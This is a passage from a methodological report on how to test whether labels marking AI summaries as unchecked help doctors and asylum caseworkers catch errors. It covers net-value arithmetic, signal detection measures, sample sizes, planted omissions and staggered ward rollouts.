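In its pilots, the Home Office removed 9 percent of its asylum summaries as faulty. With that share and the invented results above, the net value is:

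V = 0.09 × 10 − 0.91 × 1 = −0.01 points

The label would do almost exactly as much harm as good. The next table keeps the gain at 10 points and the loss at 1 point, and changes only the share of faulty summaries. The last two rows use the range of estimates for the asylum tool after its rollout.

| Faulty summaries | Net value (points) | Extra correct decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 | −89 |
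| 5% | −0.45 | −45 |
| 9% | −0.01 | −1 |
| 15% | +0.65 | +65 |
| 22% | +1.42 | +142 |

The label does as much good as harm when *e* equals c/(g + c), which is 1/11 here, or about 9.1 percent, and more harm than good below that share.

The formula counts every decision equally, but missing an allergy can be far worse than doubting a correct entry. If a mistake on a faulty summary does ten times as much harm as a mistake on a correct one, the first term is ten times as large, and the same label breaks even when only about 1 percent of summaries are faulty. The formula also leaves out time. If the label led doctors to open the chart for one summary in five, at five minutes each, they would spend about 167 extra hours on 10,000 summaries.

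#### The share of errors in the test and in practice

The share of faulty summaries has to come from an audit of real ones, because researchers choose the share in an experiment and usually set it high to save time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. In the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, half of one group's cases contained errors.

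In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

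That is encouraging, because the traffic light could vary with the risk of error. But the 7.6 points are an average over equal numbers of faulty and sound cases. The table treats the points as if they were correct decisions and shows three ways to reach that average, and the net value of each if only 9 percent of recommendations were faulty.

| Effect on faulty cases | Effect on sound cases | Average in the trial | Net value at 9% faulty |
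|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −2.7 |

The same main result could therefore mean a large benefit or a loss in practice. The trial also can't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure caused the effect, since the physicians saw both or neither.

A high share of errors may also change how people read. A doctor who finds mistakes in half the summaries will probably start checking all of them, with or without a label. A test with two faulty summaries in 20 is closer to ordinary work, though it needs more readers.

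### Weight on advice and signal detection

The share of correct decisions may not show how readers reached them. A doctor who was right before she saw the summary may have ignored it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds.

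Weight on advice measures how far someone moves toward the advice when the answer is a number:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of returning to the hospital at 20 percent, reads a summary that gives 60 percent, and settles on 40. Her weight on the summary is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.5. If a label had led her to settle on 30 instead, the weight would be 0.25. A selective label would reduce the weight on faulty summaries but not on accurate ones.

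The measure fails when the first answer already matches the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about yes-or-no decisions, where reliance can't be measured if the person agreed with the advice from the start. The two-step procedure also differs from ordinary use, where a summary is often the first thing a doctor reads. People are less open to a summary once they have seen other evidence, so the test may underestimate its influence.

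A reader may reject a summary because she can tell that it is wrong or because she has become more cautious about everything, and signal detection theory separates these two reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice by measuring how often people follow correct advice (the hit rate) and how often they follow wrong advice (the false-alarm rate).

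The method converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the hit rate's z-score minus the false-alarm rate's. Response bias is the negative of the two z-scores' average, so a negative number means the reader tends to accept advice. The first two rows below use the invented results from earlier, on the assumption that a doctor who doesn't follow a faulty summary decides correctly.

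| | Follow accurate summaries | Follow faulty summaries | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Selective label | 89% | 40% | 1.48 | −0.49 |
| Label that only adds caution | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

Both labels keep the same number of doctors from being misled by faulty summaries, but only the selective label makes doctors better at telling faulty summaries from accurate ones.

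Berger and colleagues used data from ten experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, these averages give a discrimination of only about 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63 toward rejecting advice. A label that made these people more cautious would have made their decisions worse, because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

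They also tested an alternative that needs no label. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. A hospital could include a version of this method in a trial to see whether a label is the best use of its money.

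### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in correct decisions on faulty summaries from 50 to 60 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of judgments for each arm, with and without the label:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

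The number 1.96 comes from the false-positive risk, and 0.84 comes from the power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference to detect.

The formula applies when every judgment comes from a different reader. Two judgments by the same doctor tend to be alike, so the second adds less information. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where *m* is the number of faulty summaries per reader and *r* is the correlation between one reader's judgments. With two faulty summaries per doctor and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises to 462 judgments per arm, which takes 231 doctors per arm, or 462 doctors across both arms.

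For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the trial. Gao and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials for each of several assumptions about how much their participants would vary, and counted how often the analysis detected the effect.

#### Why the interaction needs more

The selective effect is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the chance variation of all four combinations instead of two. If all four had similar variation, detecting a 10-point interaction would take twice as many judgments in each combination, and four times as many in total, as detecting a simple 10-point difference. In the invented example, decisions on accurate summaries vary less because most are correct, but detecting its 11-point selective effect still takes about 440 judgments in each combination, or 1,760 in total, compared with 770 for the simple comparison.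 These numbers also rise when readers make several judgments each.

A small study can easily miss a real interaction. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 physicians, is a good example of how to report a nonsignificant result. It found no significant difference in how much AI helped more and less senior physicians (P = 0.10), but warns that this is not evidence of equal benefit because the study may have been too small.

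The loss on accurate summaries is even harder to measure. If 9 percent of summaries contain errors, a one-point loss on the accurate ones would cancel the label's whole gain on the inaccurate ones, but detecting a fall from 90 to 89 percent would take about 14,700 judgments per arm. If each of the 462 doctors also read 18 accurate summaries, and the correlation were the same, the test would measure the loss to within about 2.7 points either way. The label's net value would then remain uncertain by about 2.5 points, with nearly all of that uncertainty coming from the accurate summaries.

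Researchers often neglect to measure how often people reject correct advice. Only eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported this, while 13 reported how often people followed wrong advice. A practical solution is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and design the test to rule it out, as Gao and colleagues did for the quality of work with Scout. If the label does no harm, ruling out a loss of three points takes about 1,570 independent judgments per arm.

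### A measure for each stage of label survival

If the label has no effect on decisions, the hospital needs to know why. The label needs a better position on the screen if nobody notices it, but if doctors notice it and have no time to act on it, their workload needs to change.

| Stage | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | Audit of records and screens | The code is in the record but not on the screen |
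| Noticed | Eye tracking, clicks or a question afterward | A reader can look at a label without taking it in |
| Remembered | Recall test after a delay | Some correct answers are guesses |
| Used | Planted errors and a log of opened sources | A reader can open the source and still miss the error |
| Carried into the new record | Inspection of the final document | The label may be there although nobody read it |

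Eye tracking needs careful interpretation. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), readers' eyes paused less often on the rating scale when the label named a human author. The paper's explanation is that readers may have been confident in the information, but they may also have been less careful. Answers to a direct question about who wrote the summary are easier to interpret, but the question should come after the decision so that it doesn't remind readers of the label.

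For the recall test, researchers could show doctors a fact a few days later and ask whether it came from the chart, a colleague or an unchecked AI summary. With three options, a third of guesses will be right. If 60 percent of answers are correct, and everyone who doesn't remember guesses at random, only 40 percent of the doctors remember the source.

Record systems can provide some evidence of whether people use a label. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a health care provider in Kenya, tracked how often clinicians left its AI tool's red alerts unresolved. Coaching and recognition for good use helped reduce that rate substantially. An ignored alert is a sign of a problem only if the alert was right, so Penda also reviewed the red alerts and found them generally of high quality. A hospital could similarly count how often doctors open the chart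 after seeing a "not checked" label, then examine whether they corrected the faulty entries.

Liu and colleagues coded each doubtful diagnosis in the final document as hardened if the new summary stated it as confirmed, carried if it remained a possibility, and dropped if it was absent. This scheme would suit labels well. For the invented patient, "penicillin-allergic" would be coded as hardened, and "possible penicillin allergy, from an unchecked AI summary" as carried. Their comparison summaries, from records without the added diagnosis, were also useful because a clinician found that one already mentioned the condition.

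Measuring how much of an AI draft remains in the signed note is a poor substitute for this inspection. *KnowBench* (2026) uses such a measure but warns that "acceptance is not correctness". Some of the remaining text comes from earlier visits, and clinicians may have kept it without reading it.

### Planting omissions as well as inventions

Researchers can plant an invention more easily than an omission, because they only have to add a false statement. But a test that uses only inventions would probably overstate how well a label works, because omissions are harder to notice.

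In a small study in *CARE*, three clinicians read source records beside AI summaries and looked for important sentences that the summaries had left out. They found about half (50.4 percent). When software also flagged possible omissions, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79.0 percent. The clinicians were also among the study's authors, so ordinary users might find fewer.

Researchers can plant an omission by taking an accurate summary and removing one fact the decision depends on, such as the rash. They should also remove any trace of that fact and add something harmless to keep the length the same. A doctor can then get the decision right only by opening the chart or asking the patient.

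The two kinds of error need separate results. Suppose 9 percent of summaries are faulty, 7 percent through omissions and 2 percent through inventions. If the label adds 10 points on inventions but only 2 on omissions, and still costs 1 point on sound summaries, its net value is:

V = 0.02 × 10 + 0.07 × 2 − 0.91 × 1 = −0.57 points

A test that planted only inventions would have put it at about zero.

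Researchers can use documented errors instead of inventing their own. *One note in three* comes with 618 verified failures from three AI scribes, each with evidence from the consultation. The consultations were simulated or scripted, so the failures contain no real patient's data. The study recommends an experiment on which of these failures clinicians catch at a realistic reading speed. Adding a label for half the clinicians would also test the label.

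### Tests in live use

A laboratory test can't show whether doctors still notice a label after a year. For that, a hospital could use a staggered rollout, in which wards start using the label a few at a time, in random order. With 12 wards, three might start each month. In the first month the hospital compares three labeled wards with nine unlabeled ones, in the second month six with six, and so on. If a software update improves all the summaries in the second month, it affects both groups, so the hospital won't mistake the improvement for an effect of the label.

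Every ward eventually gets the label, which makes this design easier to accept for staff who think it wrong to withhold one. Results from the wards that started first also show whether the effect fades. Random order matters because wards that volunteer to start early may already be more careful.

Planting errors in live records would be wrong because a false allergy entry could harm a patient, and an altered asylum summary could help send someone back to danger. Auditors therefore have to find errors that occur naturally. If 9 percent of summaries are faulty, they would have to compare about 4,280 summaries per arm with their sources to find 385 faulty ones. They would need more because summaries from the same ward tend to be similar. An auditor who finds a dangerous error also has to warn the doctor at once, so the hospital can count only the decisions doctors made before the warning.

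Simulation avoids most of these problems. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a test inbox, separate from the live record system, where clinicians can try out AI drafts and authorship marks on patient messages. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, medical students acted out five Spanish and English consultations with 20 scripted interpreting errors, and the researchers traced which errors reached the AI's notes. A similar script could test asylum summaries without involving a real claimant.

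Participants should know that some summaries may contain errors, but not which ones. Both arms receive this warning, so the comparison stays fair. However, the warning may itself act as a label and make the real label look less useful. Afterward, the researchers should explain what they planted, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they told participants that the chatbot's approval had been part of the experiment.

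### How existing studies measure up

The table shows what outcome each of the main studies recorded and whether the study varied a label, included both faulty and sound content, and had professional readers.

| Study | Label varied | Faulty and sound content | Outcome | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | AI or human adviser | Yes, 2 of 8 wrong | Diagnosis and rating | Yes |
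| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Accuracy ratings or none | Yes, 3 of 6 wrong | Diagnostic reasoning | Yes |
| Lin and Zhang | AI notice or none | Yes, 4 of 8 false | Rating only | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three warnings or none | No, always sycophantic | Ratings and intentions | No |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | No | Yes, 3 of 6 wrong in one group | Diagnosis | Yes |
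| *First Impressions* | No, reading order | Summaries matched or contradicted reviews | Ratings and purchase intentions | No |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No planted errors | Completed tasks | Yes |
| Home Office | No | No, specialists removed faulty summaries | Sample of real decisions | Yes |
| Parambath and colleagues | No | No planted errors | Usability rating | Yes |

Only the first two studies meet all four criteria, and both tested diagnostic advice rather than summaries. The trial of accuracy ratings also tested a more informative signal than most hospitals display. Lin and Zhang's experiment has the right four combinations, but it measures credibility ratings rather than decisions. None of the four studies that varied a label planted an omission in a summary of a longer record, and none had readers wait a day before deciding.
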